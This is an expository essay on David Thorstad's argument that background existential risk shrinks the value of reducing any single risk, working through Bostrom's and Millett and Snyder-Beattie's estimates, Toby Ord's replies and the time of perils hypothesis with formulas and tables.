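# Background risk and the value of reducing one existential risk: David Thorstad's second "mistake"

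## What is being valued, and what Thorstad says is left out

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence are standard examples. Several philosophers have tried to estimate how much good it would do to make such a catastrophe slightly less likely, and some of their estimates are enormous. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that many of these estimates are too high. One of his reasons is background risk, the risk from every danger other than the one being reduced. Humanity could escape one catastrophe and soon fall to another, so an estimate is too high if it counts the whole human future as the benefit of preventing the first.

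### Why a tiny reduction can look enormous

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also prevents later generations from existing. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates how many future lives are at stake. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If it can sustain one billion people for that long, the future holds 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

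The next step uses expected value, the standard way to compare actions with uncertain results. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people, for example, has an expected value of five lives. Suppose an action lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected gain of 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Bostrom thought this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, his lower bound on the number of future lives is 10⁵².

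The calculation rests on assumptions about value that Bostrom states explicitly. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only because of our choices. Someone who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy people will reject these assumptions, but any objection from someone who accepts them must be to another part of the calculation.

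Calculations like this are a main support for longtermism, the view that the best actions we can take now are largely those with the best effects on the far future. Two of its leading defenders, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, estimate that early work on detecting dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. The charity evaluator GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life with malaria bed nets at about $5,000, some 35,000 times as much. Thorstad converts GiveWell's figures into a cost of about $100 per life-year, which he uses as his short-termist benchmark. A project to protect the far future must cost less than this per life-year to be the better use of the money.

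### Three complaints about the sum

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds three faults in estimates of this kind.

1. They credit an intervention with lowering risk over the whole of humanity's future, although people alive today can mostly affect the risk in nearby centuries.
2. They ignore background risk, the existential risk that the intervention leaves unchanged.
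3. They set the future population at the number of people that Earth or space could support, although demographers expect far fewer.

A relative reduction removes a fraction of the existing risk, so a 10 per cent relative reduction takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18 per cent. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points, so a reduction of ten points takes the same risk down to 10 per cent. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ has to be an absolute reduction, because otherwise he would need to multiply his answer by the starting level of risk.

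The other distinction is between period risk and cumulative risk. Period risk is the probability of existential catastrophe in one period, here a century. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one such catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of getting through N centuries without one is (1 − r)ᴺ, and the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Even a risk of 1 per cent per century gives a cumulative risk of about 63 per cent over a hundred centuries, and a risk of 20 per cent per century gives about 89 per cent over ten.

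Bostrom's billion years are ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a constant rate of risk, the risk per century must be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6, but the difference doesn't affect his point.) Yet many of the people who worry most about extinction put this century's risk far higher. Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice*, says one in six, and the median estimate among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes was 19 per cent. Thorstad therefore argues that Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk would require the risk per century to fall by about five orders of magnitude, and every later generation would have to keep it that low. He grants that Bostrom's calculation is not strictly false, but says it is misleading because it makes a vast change look trivial.

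In comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replies that the intervention only has to keep humanity alive, because this fall in risk may then happen for other reasons. Very low risks occur in nature, as with the nautilus family, which has lasted some 500 million years. Ord says a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such a level would be enough for Bostrom's modelling to work.

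Ord is right that preventing a catastrophe this century preserves whatever chance of a long future there was. But his one-in-a-million chance is too small to support Bostrom's conservative estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, so reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. To reach Bostrom's figure, Ord needs either a much higher chance that risk will fall, which he does believe in, or the much larger futures that Bostrom also describes.

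The complaint about population is independent of all this. Bostrom's figure of a billion people is an estimate of how many Earth could sustain, and Greaves and MacAskill likewise multiply a region's capacity by the time humanity might spend there. Thorstad objects that the size of modern populations depends on how many children people want. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion people are still to be born, even with no extinction risk. Ord answers that adding cases of population collapse would change the expected value little, since most of that value comes from the largest futures.

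### The risks that remain

In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad uses a medical case to explain the intuition behind the worry about high risk. He is 34, and if he had cancer he would accept an unpleasant treatment with an even chance of success, because if it worked he could expect to live a long time. At 95 he might well prefer a hospice. The treatment would be just as effective against the cancer, but even if it worked he would probably die of something else within a year or two. Thorstad thinks humanity resembles the older patient if it runs a 15 or 20 per cent risk of extinction century after century.

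The target risk, b, is the single risk that an intervention reduces. The letter comes from Thorstad's main example, an estimate of the value of biosecurity spending. The background risk, n, is all the existential risk that the intervention does not affect. Total risk per century is r = b + n.

Suppose that total risk is 20 per cent per century, made up of 1 point of target risk and 19 points of background risk, and that a programme permanently eliminates the target risk. The chance of surviving the next ten centuries rises from 10.7 per cent to 12.2. If there were no background risk, the same programme would raise that chance from 90.4 per cent to 100, and every later century would be safe too. The programme removes one point of risk per century in both cases, but the expected future it protects is much longer when there is no background risk.

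Bostrom's own scenario shrinks in the same way once the calculation counts each century only in proportion to the chance of reaching it. Thorstad works out the expected number of future lives at three levels of constant total risk, with the population held at Bostrom's one billion:

| Total risk per century | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's original figure | 10¹⁶ |
| 0.1 per cent | 10¹² |
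| 1 per cent | 10¹¹ |
| 20 per cent | 4 × 10⁹ |

If total risk is 20 per cent per century, the future is two and a half million times smaller than the one Bostrom used in his calculation. Even at 0.1 per cent, which most writers on the subject would consider optimistic, it is ten thousand times smaller. These figures come from a constant-risk model, in which total risk per century stays the same for ever unless someone intervenes, so a critic who expects risk to fall will not accept them as a forecast.

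### Where the argument came from

Thorstad developed the second "mistake" from an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The simplest form of the model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of existential catastrophe, and that any such catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no further value. The expected future is then worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

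Thorstad concluded that, in the simple model, a high existential risk adds nothing to the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction. Going from 20 per cent to 10 is worth exactly as much as going from 2 per cent to 1. A reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, and a hundred times less at 20 per cent than at 0.2. Many readers found this odd, because people who want more effort against existential risk usually argue that the risk is high. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of this paper in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, attacks what it calls the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value.

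That work mostly treats existential risk as one quantity and examines what follows if it is high. The second "mistake" applies the same reasoning to a project aimed at one risk among several. Ord does not dispute this part of the mathematics. He points out that *The Precipice* had already made broadly the same observation about high risk per period, and he disagrees with Thorstad about whether risk will stay high.

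Thorstad published the new argument first as blog posts and then, in July 2023, as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford institute where he had been a postdoctoral fellow. *Ethics* published the journal version as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad 2024), without the "Three" in the working paper's title.

One sentence of the introduction also changed before publication. In the submitted draft, as in the working paper, Thorstad wrote that under many assumptions "the value of existential risk mitigation will be far from astronomical". A referee found this too weak. Thorstad later recounted in a forum comment that he rewrote it to say that under many assumptions "short-termist interventions will be more valuable than long-termist interventions", even within models that leading effective altruists have proposed. (Effective altruists try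 to use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) The new claim is stronger, because a project could fall far short of astronomical value and still save life-years more cheaply than bed nets do. Evidence for the draft's sentence is therefore not by itself evidence for the published one.

Thorstad's title alludes to Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", and Ord objects to the comparison. Parfit was correcting how people reason about morality, for instance about each person's share in a joint result. Thorstad accepts his opponents' moral reasoning and disputes their assumptions about future risk and future population. Ord would call these differing "modelling assumptions", and he thinks Thorstad's are more misleading. Ord has a point about the word "mistake". An estimate that leaves out background risk without saying so is incomplete, but one that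 assumes later safety and gives reasons for it contains no arithmetic error, so the dispute is then about those reasons.

### What Thorstad grants and what he sets aside

For this argument, Thorstad grants totalism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. He also assumes that the value of an action lies in its consequences, and he compares actions by expected value. There are well-known ways to resist longtermism by denying one of these assumptions, such as giving future people less weight, refusing to gamble on tiny probabilities, or holding that duties to people now alive come first. Thorstad uses none of them here. He told Pierson and Gibert that he is a consequentialist himself, and he wants an objection that longtermists cannot dismiss by pointing to their ethics.

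He also thinks the other objections depend on this one. If saving a life through asteroid detection costs fourteen cents, a modest discount on future people or a modest preference for safe bets will hardly alter the choice, but either may do so if the true cost is thousands of times higher.

Thorstad models only extinction, leaving out catastrophes in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. His reasons are that many of the estimates he criticises do the same, that the value left after such a catastrophe may be small anyway, and that including it would make the models much more complicated. But Bostrom regards these other outcomes as comparable in seriousness to extinction, and Thorstad accepted in the interview that someone who thought extinction unlikely, but the other catastrophes fairly likely and severe, could still have a case for longtermism.

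The paper also mostly leaves aside the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad had argued against it in 2022 and returns to it only briefly. If the hypothesis is true, background risk is high only for the next few centuries, and humanity will still have most of the future Bostrom describes ahead of it if it survives them.

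## Adding the other risks to the estimate

Thorstad tests the effect of background risk on a published estimate of the value of biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, calculated what it would cost to save a life-year by making human extinction from disease less likely. They divide the cost of a programme by the number of life-years it can be expected to save:

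cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in a century without the programme. Because N is far below one, it is effectively a probability, the same quantity as Thorstad's b. L is the number of life-years lost if the catastrophe happens, and R is the fraction by which the programme reduces the risk.

The programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate from World Bank figures that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. The World Bank expected such measures to prevent at least 20 per cent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume they would reduce the risk of extinction from a pandemic by only 1 per cent, because anyone building a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design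 it to defeat medical countermeasures. For L, they suppose that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and they round the result to 10¹⁶ life-years.

With those values, the cost per life-year is $0.0025 divided by N, the probability of a biological extinction. They estimate N in three ways.

- Model 1 uses the 2008 Oxford conference survey. The median participant gave a 0.05 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 2 per cent chance that an engineered one would.
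- Model 2 starts from a risk assessment of laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, which implies a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance per year of a resulting pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".
- Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and wars, which follow a power law: each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by a constant factor. They extend the curve to events that kill five billion people and assume that a tenth of those lead to extinction.

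The resulting costs run from about 12 cents to $1,600 per life-year. Health services in rich countries commonly pay up to $100,000.

### Putting total risk into the sum

Thorstad keeps the programme, its price and the population of ten billion, which makes 10¹² life-years per century. He replaces the fixed million-year future with a constant-risk model in which total risk per century is r = b + n. (Adding the two assumes that a biological and a non-biological catastrophe never fall in the same century, which makes little difference at these levels.) Each century then counts only in proportion to the chance of surviving it, so the expected future without the programme is

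10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = 10¹² × (1/r − 1).

Thorstad ends the sum at 10,000 centuries but calculates it as if it were infinite. At a risk of 1 per cent or more, this makes almost no difference to the result, because humanity would have almost no chance of lasting that long.

Suppose first that the programme cuts biological risk by 1 per cent in every century. Total risk falls permanently from r to r − 0.01b, and the gain in life-years is the difference between two sums of the same form:

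10¹² × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)).

If the programme cuts the risk in this century only, the chance of getting through the century rises by 0.01b. Getting through it is worth this century's 10¹² life-years plus the expected value of everything later, which is 10¹² × (1/r − 1). Together they make 10¹²/r, so the gain is

10¹² × 0.01b / r.

If b is 2 per cent, the survey's figure for engineered pandemics, and total risk is 20 per cent, then cutting b by one per cent lowers total risk by 0.0002. If the cut is permanent, the gain is 0.0002 / (0.2 × 0.1998), or about 0.005, which means five billion life-years at $50 each. If it lasts only this century, the gain is 0.0002 / 0.2, or 0.001, which means one billion life-years at $250 each, compared with 12.5 cents each in the original estimate.

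Thorstad's working paper gives these costs per life-year for all three models:

| Model | Original | Permanent cut, r = 20% | Permanent cut, r = 1% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $0.25–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $13–50 |
| 2 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $30–1,500 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 3 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

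Thorstad's short-termist benchmark is $100. If risk is cut in this century alone, biosecurity beats that benchmark only in the survey-based model with total risk at 1 per cent.

### Which comparison is fair

Thorstad describes the original estimate as valuing a 1 per cent cut in biological risk across all time periods. He therefore presents the step from a permanent cut to a single century's cut as a further correction, which fixes a confusion between cumulative risk and period risk. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie price one century of protection and count the catastrophes expected in one century. Their estimate should be compared with the one-century formula, because the permanent-cut columns include protection that the programme's $250 billion doesn't buy.

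Those columns can also mislead in the other direction, by making background risk look harmless when total risk is 1 per cent. They nearly reproduce the original costs at that level, but only because two large changes cancel out. The expected future contains a hundredth of the original 10¹⁶ life-years, while a permanent cut in risk is worth about a hundred times as much as a cut lasting one century.

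In the one-century formula, adding the other risks changes only L, the number of life-years at stake. If total risk is 20 per cent, L falls from 10¹⁶ to 5 × 10¹², which raises the cost per life-year by a factor of 2,000. If total risk is 1 per cent, L falls to 10¹⁴ and the cost rises by a factor of 100.

The original estimate of 10¹⁶ implicitly assumes a total risk of 0.01 per cent per century, because 10¹²/r equals 10¹⁶ when r is 0.0001. A species facing that risk lasts 10,000 centuries on average, which is the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from the record of other species. So they arguably included background risk but set it very low, a choice Ord defends as reasonable.

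The survey's estimates fit badly with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's Model 1. The 2 per cent for engineered pandemics alone is two hundred times the total risk that a million-year future implies. Both numbers can be right only if biological risk falls steeply after this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention technological advances that might cause such a fall, but they don't include it in their calculation.

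Thorstad mentions a related fault in a footnote. Risky futures hold fewer lives, so N and L move in opposite directions, and estimating them separately and multiplying the results tends to overstate the benefit. Suppose two worlds are equally likely: a dangerous one, where N is 0.02 and L is 10¹⁴, and a safe one, where N is 0.0002 and L is 10¹⁶. The expected loss is 2 × 10¹² life-years in both worlds, but multiplying the average N by the average L gives about twenty-five times as much. In his comments on Thorstad, Ord found this fault more intriguing than the second mistake itself and wished Thorstad had developed it.

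### What the corrected costs depend on

With this programme's price and effect, the one-century formula reduces to something very simple:

cost per life-year = $25 × r/b.

Whether the programme beats the $100 benchmark depends only on biological risk's share of all existential risk. It does if that share is more than a quarter, whether the total is 20 per cent or 1 per cent. A cheaper programme would beat the benchmark with a smaller share, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think far cheaper ways of reducing extreme biological risks probably exist.

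This explains the huge figures for Models 2 and 3. In the 20 per cent column, Thorstad pairs a biological risk of between about two in a million and 1.4 in ten thousand with a total taken from people who think extinction quite likely. Nearly all of the 20 per cent must therefore come from other risks. That is possible, but the small numbers come from deliberately conservative extrapolation and the large one from expert opinion. Applying the conservative methods to every risk would presumably give a much lower total. It is safer to take both numbers from one source. The 2008 survey's estimates are 2 per cent for engineered pandemics and 19 per cent for extinction from all causes, which gives about $240 per life-year. On those figures, biosecurity is still less cost-effective than bed nets, but by a factor of two or three rather than thousands.

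Two figures in the working paper also need correcting. Thorstad gives the lower N in Model 1 as 0.005, but the original value is 0.0005, and the original top cost of $5, which he reproduces, follows only from that smaller value. With the correct value, the top cost for a one-century cut is $10,000 instead of $1,000 at a total risk of 20 per cent, and $500 instead of $50 at 1 per cent. The $13 figure is also wrong. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he capped biological risk at 1 per cent in that case, because b cannot exceed r, but $13 is the result for b = 2 per cent. With the cap, the cost is $25, which is the lowest that any combination of risks can give.

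Both slips make biosecurity look cheaper than it should, so correcting them strengthens Thorstad's argument. However, the $10,000 figure needs some care, because the 0.0005 is the survey's estimate for natural pandemics alone, not a low estimate of biological risk as a whole. Model 3's range likewise runs from the risk of biological warfare to the risk of bioterrorism. These risks are separate, so a full estimate would add them.

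Much of the original article's conclusion still holds. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mainly wanted to compare extinction risks with the smaller attacks that biosecurity budgets usually address. They estimate that the same programme would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year saved from attacks that kill tens of thousands of people, and more for smaller attacks. Even with total risk at 20 per cent, preventing extinction remains cheaper than this under Models 1 and 3, although Model 3 no longer gives the hundredfold advantage they reported. Only Model 2's cost range now overlaps with that of ordinary biosecurity.

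Better health systems would also save lives in pandemics that do not threaten extinction. This benefit is negligible compared with a future of 10¹⁶ life-years, but it can be decisive if the future is much shorter. The 1918 pandemic killed over fifty million people. Preventing a fifth of the deaths in one pandemic of that scale would save about 500 million life-years, assuming each person saved lives another fifty years. That is half of what the programme gains from reducing extinction risk in the worked example above, and far more than it gains from doing so in Model 2 or 3 at the same total risk.

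### Larger futures

Thorstad applies the same correction to other estimates of the future population that are based on how many people a region could hold. The first estimate below comes from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and the others come from MacAskill's work with Greaves.

| Scenario | Original future lives | r = 20% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 500 million years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
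| Earth, 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The two Earth scenarios initially differ by a factor of 500, but the difference disappears once risk is constant and well above zero. Humanity is then very unlikely to survive to the later centuries, so it hardly matters how long Earth would remain habitable.

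The estimates for the space scenarios remain enormous even at 20 per cent, partly because Thorstad generously spreads their populations evenly over time, as if the galaxy were already full. Light takes about a thousand centuries to cross the Milky Way. At 20 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving that long is around 10⁻⁹⁷, so a galaxy that fills up only then adds almost nothing to the estimate. At 1 per cent, the chance is about four in 100,000, and 10²⁷ lives multiplied by that is still 4 × 10²². Background risk therefore undermines the estimates for a future on Earth much more reliably than those for a future in space, unless the risk is very high or settlement is very slow.

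### The "dialectical flip"

If higher background risk makes a given reduction in risk less valuable, campaigners who stress how great the danger is may be helping their opponents, and sceptics who call it small may be helping the campaigners. Thorstad calls this a "dialectical flip".

Whether a higher risk estimate makes biosecurity more or less valuable depends on which risk is higher. If background risk is 19 per cent and biological risk is 1 per cent, saving a life-year through biosecurity costs $500. If biological risk is 5 per cent instead, the cost falls to $120, even though the world is more dangerous. Cutting background risk to 4 per cent while biological risk stays at 1 per cent has about the same effect. Evidence that engineered pandemics are likely therefore strengthens the case for biosecurity, while evidence of high risk from nuclear war or advanced AI weakens it.

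The flip also doesn't apply to cutting this century's total risk by a given fraction. In the simple model of *High risk, low reward*, such a cut has the same value at any level of risk. But if later centuries are worth more than this one, for example because more people will be alive, the cut is worth less when risk stays high, and the difference is larger the faster value grows. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value at a risk of 20 per cent, and fifty times its value at 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the two figures are 4.5 and nearly 50,000 times the present century's value.

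Thorstad allows that there may be an opposing effect, because a risk that is already low may be harder to reduce. Cutting a risk from 20 per cent to 19 per cent could be much easier than cutting one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

Ord, who had made much the same point in *The Precipice*, thinks the damage is limited. In his comments on Thorstad, he writes that if risk stays high, the benefit of avoiding a near-term catastrophe drops from "overwhelming" to just "large", and begins to approach the value of protecting people already alive. The one-century formula supports this. At a total risk of 20 per cent, getting through this century is worth five centuries of human life, including this one.

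Economists have reached a similar result through discounting, which means giving future benefits less weight than present ones. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who care about their descendants and face both their own deaths and a constant risk of human extinction. Having children makes up for individual deaths, because someone else will be there to enjoy what the dead have saved, but nothing makes up for extinction. In a stable population, the discount rate therefore equals the extinction risk. Each period's weight is the previous period's weight multiplied by one minus the risk, the same factor Thorstad uses. A risk of 20 per cent per century is equivalent to discounting at about 0.22 per cent per year.

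Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will grow more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Their claim is about how people behave, whereas Thorstad's is about how much good a project does. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed a project would lower the risk, they could approve it and become more patient at the same time.

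The exception is large, since any such project aims to lower the risk. Their model also doesn't include a decision about prevention, so they infer the weaker incentive from the higher discount rate alone. But when extinction risk is higher, a project also has more risk to remove. If a project cuts this century's total risk by a given fraction, the two effects cancel exactly in Thorstad's simple model. The incentive weakens if the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, or if the added risk is one that the project doesn't reduce.

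## Deciding how long the other risks will last

An estimate that includes background risk depends on a forecast of that risk. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life only if total risk stays at 20 per cent per century forever. Suppose instead that risk stays at 20 per cent for three centuries, counting this one, and then falls permanently to 0.01 per cent. If humanity survives this century, it has a 64 per cent chance of surviving the next two, after which it can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries. Surviving this century is then worth about 6,400 centuries of life.

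More generally, let the high risk r last for T centuries, counting this one, and let s be the lower risk that follows. The number of centuries gained by surviving this one is

[1 − (1 − r)ᵀ]/r + (1 − r)ᵀ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s.

The first term is the life to be expected during the dangerous period. The second is the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the expected length of the safe future. With r at 20 per cent, the formula gives these values in centuries:

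| Later risk per century | Risk falls after 3 centuries | After 20 centuries | After 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 66 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 per cent | 640 | 19 | 5 |
| 0.01 per cent | 6,400 | 150 | 5 |

Each extra century of danger cuts the second term by a fifth, so the term halves about every three centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity's chance of outliving it is about one in 56,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards.

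Thorstad uses the same model in *High risk, low reward*, where he compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad accepts that background risk matters much less if it lasts only a few centuries. If risk fell after three centuries, the biosecurity programme would cost about 20 cents per life-year, close to the original estimate, compared with $250 if risk stayed at a constant 20 per cent. The time of perils hypothesis can therefore support the large estimates, but only if risk falls soon and to a very low level, and only if the background risks fall as well as the one a project targets.

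### Ord's reply

In his comments on Thorstad, Ord sees no mistake in Millett and Snyder-Beattie giving humanity the lifespan of a typical species. He agrees that humanity won't last that long if risk stays high, but he calls lasting high risk "a more contentious assumption". He adds that even a 1-in-400 chance of matching the nautilus family's 500 million years would make their figure an underestimate. That chance alone adds 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, which is more than the million years used for their rounded total.

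Another participant quoted Ord's remark about lasting risk and asked him why he thought so, since this was "really the heart of the disagreement". The only reason in Ord's comment is the lifespans of other species, which are weak evidence here because those species faced mostly natural dangers, not nuclear weapons or laboratories. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000. At that level of risk per century, a species lasts a million years on average. His estimate for all risks together is 1 in 6. Assuming that humanity will last as long as a typical species therefore means assuming that nearly all human-made risk will soon disappear.

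Thorstad thinks that people who believe current risk is high have particular trouble defending the assumption that it will fall. They usually attribute the current risk to new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise unless humanity also learns to control what it invents.

But permanent high risk is a strong forecast too. At 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a one-in-five-billion chance of lasting another 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, raises the same problem for a lower rate used in the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change. The review allowed for a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Anyone who uses a constant rate has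 to believe that no later generation will make itself much safer.

Neither forecast deserves to be the default, so an estimate that uses one of them should give a reason for it.

### Risks that humanity runs only once

One reason to expect background risk to fall is that some dangers may not recur. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes state risks, which come from being in a certain situation, from step or transition risks, which come from moving into a new one. It credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are a state risk, since the chance of an impact grows with each year of exposure. A transition risk generally doesn't grow with time, and it ends when the transition is over.

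The forum's entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. If people build AI systems far more capable than themselves and survive the change, they may not face the same danger again in the next century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that such systems may be impossible. In that case, they pose no danger in this century or any later one.

AI could also leave a state risk behind. The invention of nuclear weapons was a single event, but the weapons have remained a threat ever since. Similarly, building a safe advanced system doesn't by itself prevent someone else from building a dangerous one later. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts that some risk might persist unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

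Ord's figures from *The Precipice* can illustrate how much this matters. He puts the risk from AI over the next century at about 1 in 10 and total risk at about 1 in 6, which leaves about 1 in 15 for everything else if the risks simply add up. Imagine a project that removes all of this century's AI risk, and treat every existential catastrophe as an extinction. The project raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points, so it adds a tenth of whatever survival is worth:

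| What happens after this century | Value of surviving it, in centuries | Centuries added by removing AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| All risks recur at the same level | 6 | 0.6 |
| AI risk ends and the other risks stay the same | 15 | 1.5 |
| AI risk ends and the other risks fall to 0.01 per cent | 10,000 | 1,000 |

These are illustrations, since no known project could remove the whole risk. Treating AI as a transition risk raises the value only from 0.6 to 1.5 centuries, because the other risks still shorten humanity's expected future. The increase to a thousand centuries depends on also assuming that advanced AI will protect humanity almost completely from those other risks. If it reduced them only to 1 per cent per century, the project would add ten centuries.

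Assuming that AI will be protective also raises the value of work on other risks. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent this century, and removing it would add about 300 centuries in the third case. The gain of a thousand centuries, however, applies only to projects that make AI safe. A permanent ban would remove both the risk from AI and the expected protection. A delay would expose humanity to the other risks for longer. If those risks stay at 1 in 15 during the delay, and surviving AI then ends them, delaying by a century is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent or less.

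### Why risk might fall

In the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), one commenter answers the background risk argument by pointing to a response from the researcher Carl Shulman. An EA Forum entry on the time of perils quotes Shulman's reasons for thinking that existential risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries. He argues that cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks, local production would let industry regrow after a disaster, and space settlements would survive destruction on Earth. He also argues that aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, would block dangerous AI and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

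Shulman's list is the right kind of answer to Thorstad because it includes a remedy for each of several background risks. But it comes with no argument that these remedies will arrive in time and work almost perfectly.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting safety: greater wisdom, economic growth and space settlement.

Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the idea of a time of perils, thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why humanity should become wiser soon or how that would reduce risk enough. Countries such as China and India each have at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united world would look after at most twenty times as many people as any of them does. Thorstad infers that it would have at most twenty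 times as much reason to prevent extinction, which is far less than the time of perils hypothesis requires.

This calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity. A united world would have no rival states to fight a nuclear war or race each other to build weapons, so it could be much safer even if people cared no more about the future than they do now. Thorstad's much stronger objection is that nobody has shown that such unity is near.

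Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth divides workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society moves more of its labour and research into safety. Under suitable assumptions, risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after a similar proposed relationship between wealth and pollution.

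Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption creates the danger. The risks that worry people most, from AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Ord, for example, opposes research on deflecting asteroids, because the same methods could direct one towards Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would prefer others to pay for preventing extinction, and politicians have little reason to plan for distant generations.

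Later work at least partly answers the objection about consumption. In the December version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat technology as the source of risk. They argue that faster development can still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and becomes rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stopping progress isn't safe once a risky technology exists, and that further progress may provide the remedy.

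These results concern how faster growth affects risk, and they don't show that safety will come within a few centuries. In Aschenbrenner's original model, risk may keep rising for several centuries before it falls. The case for faster growth still depends on policy, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that extreme policy failures could reverse it.

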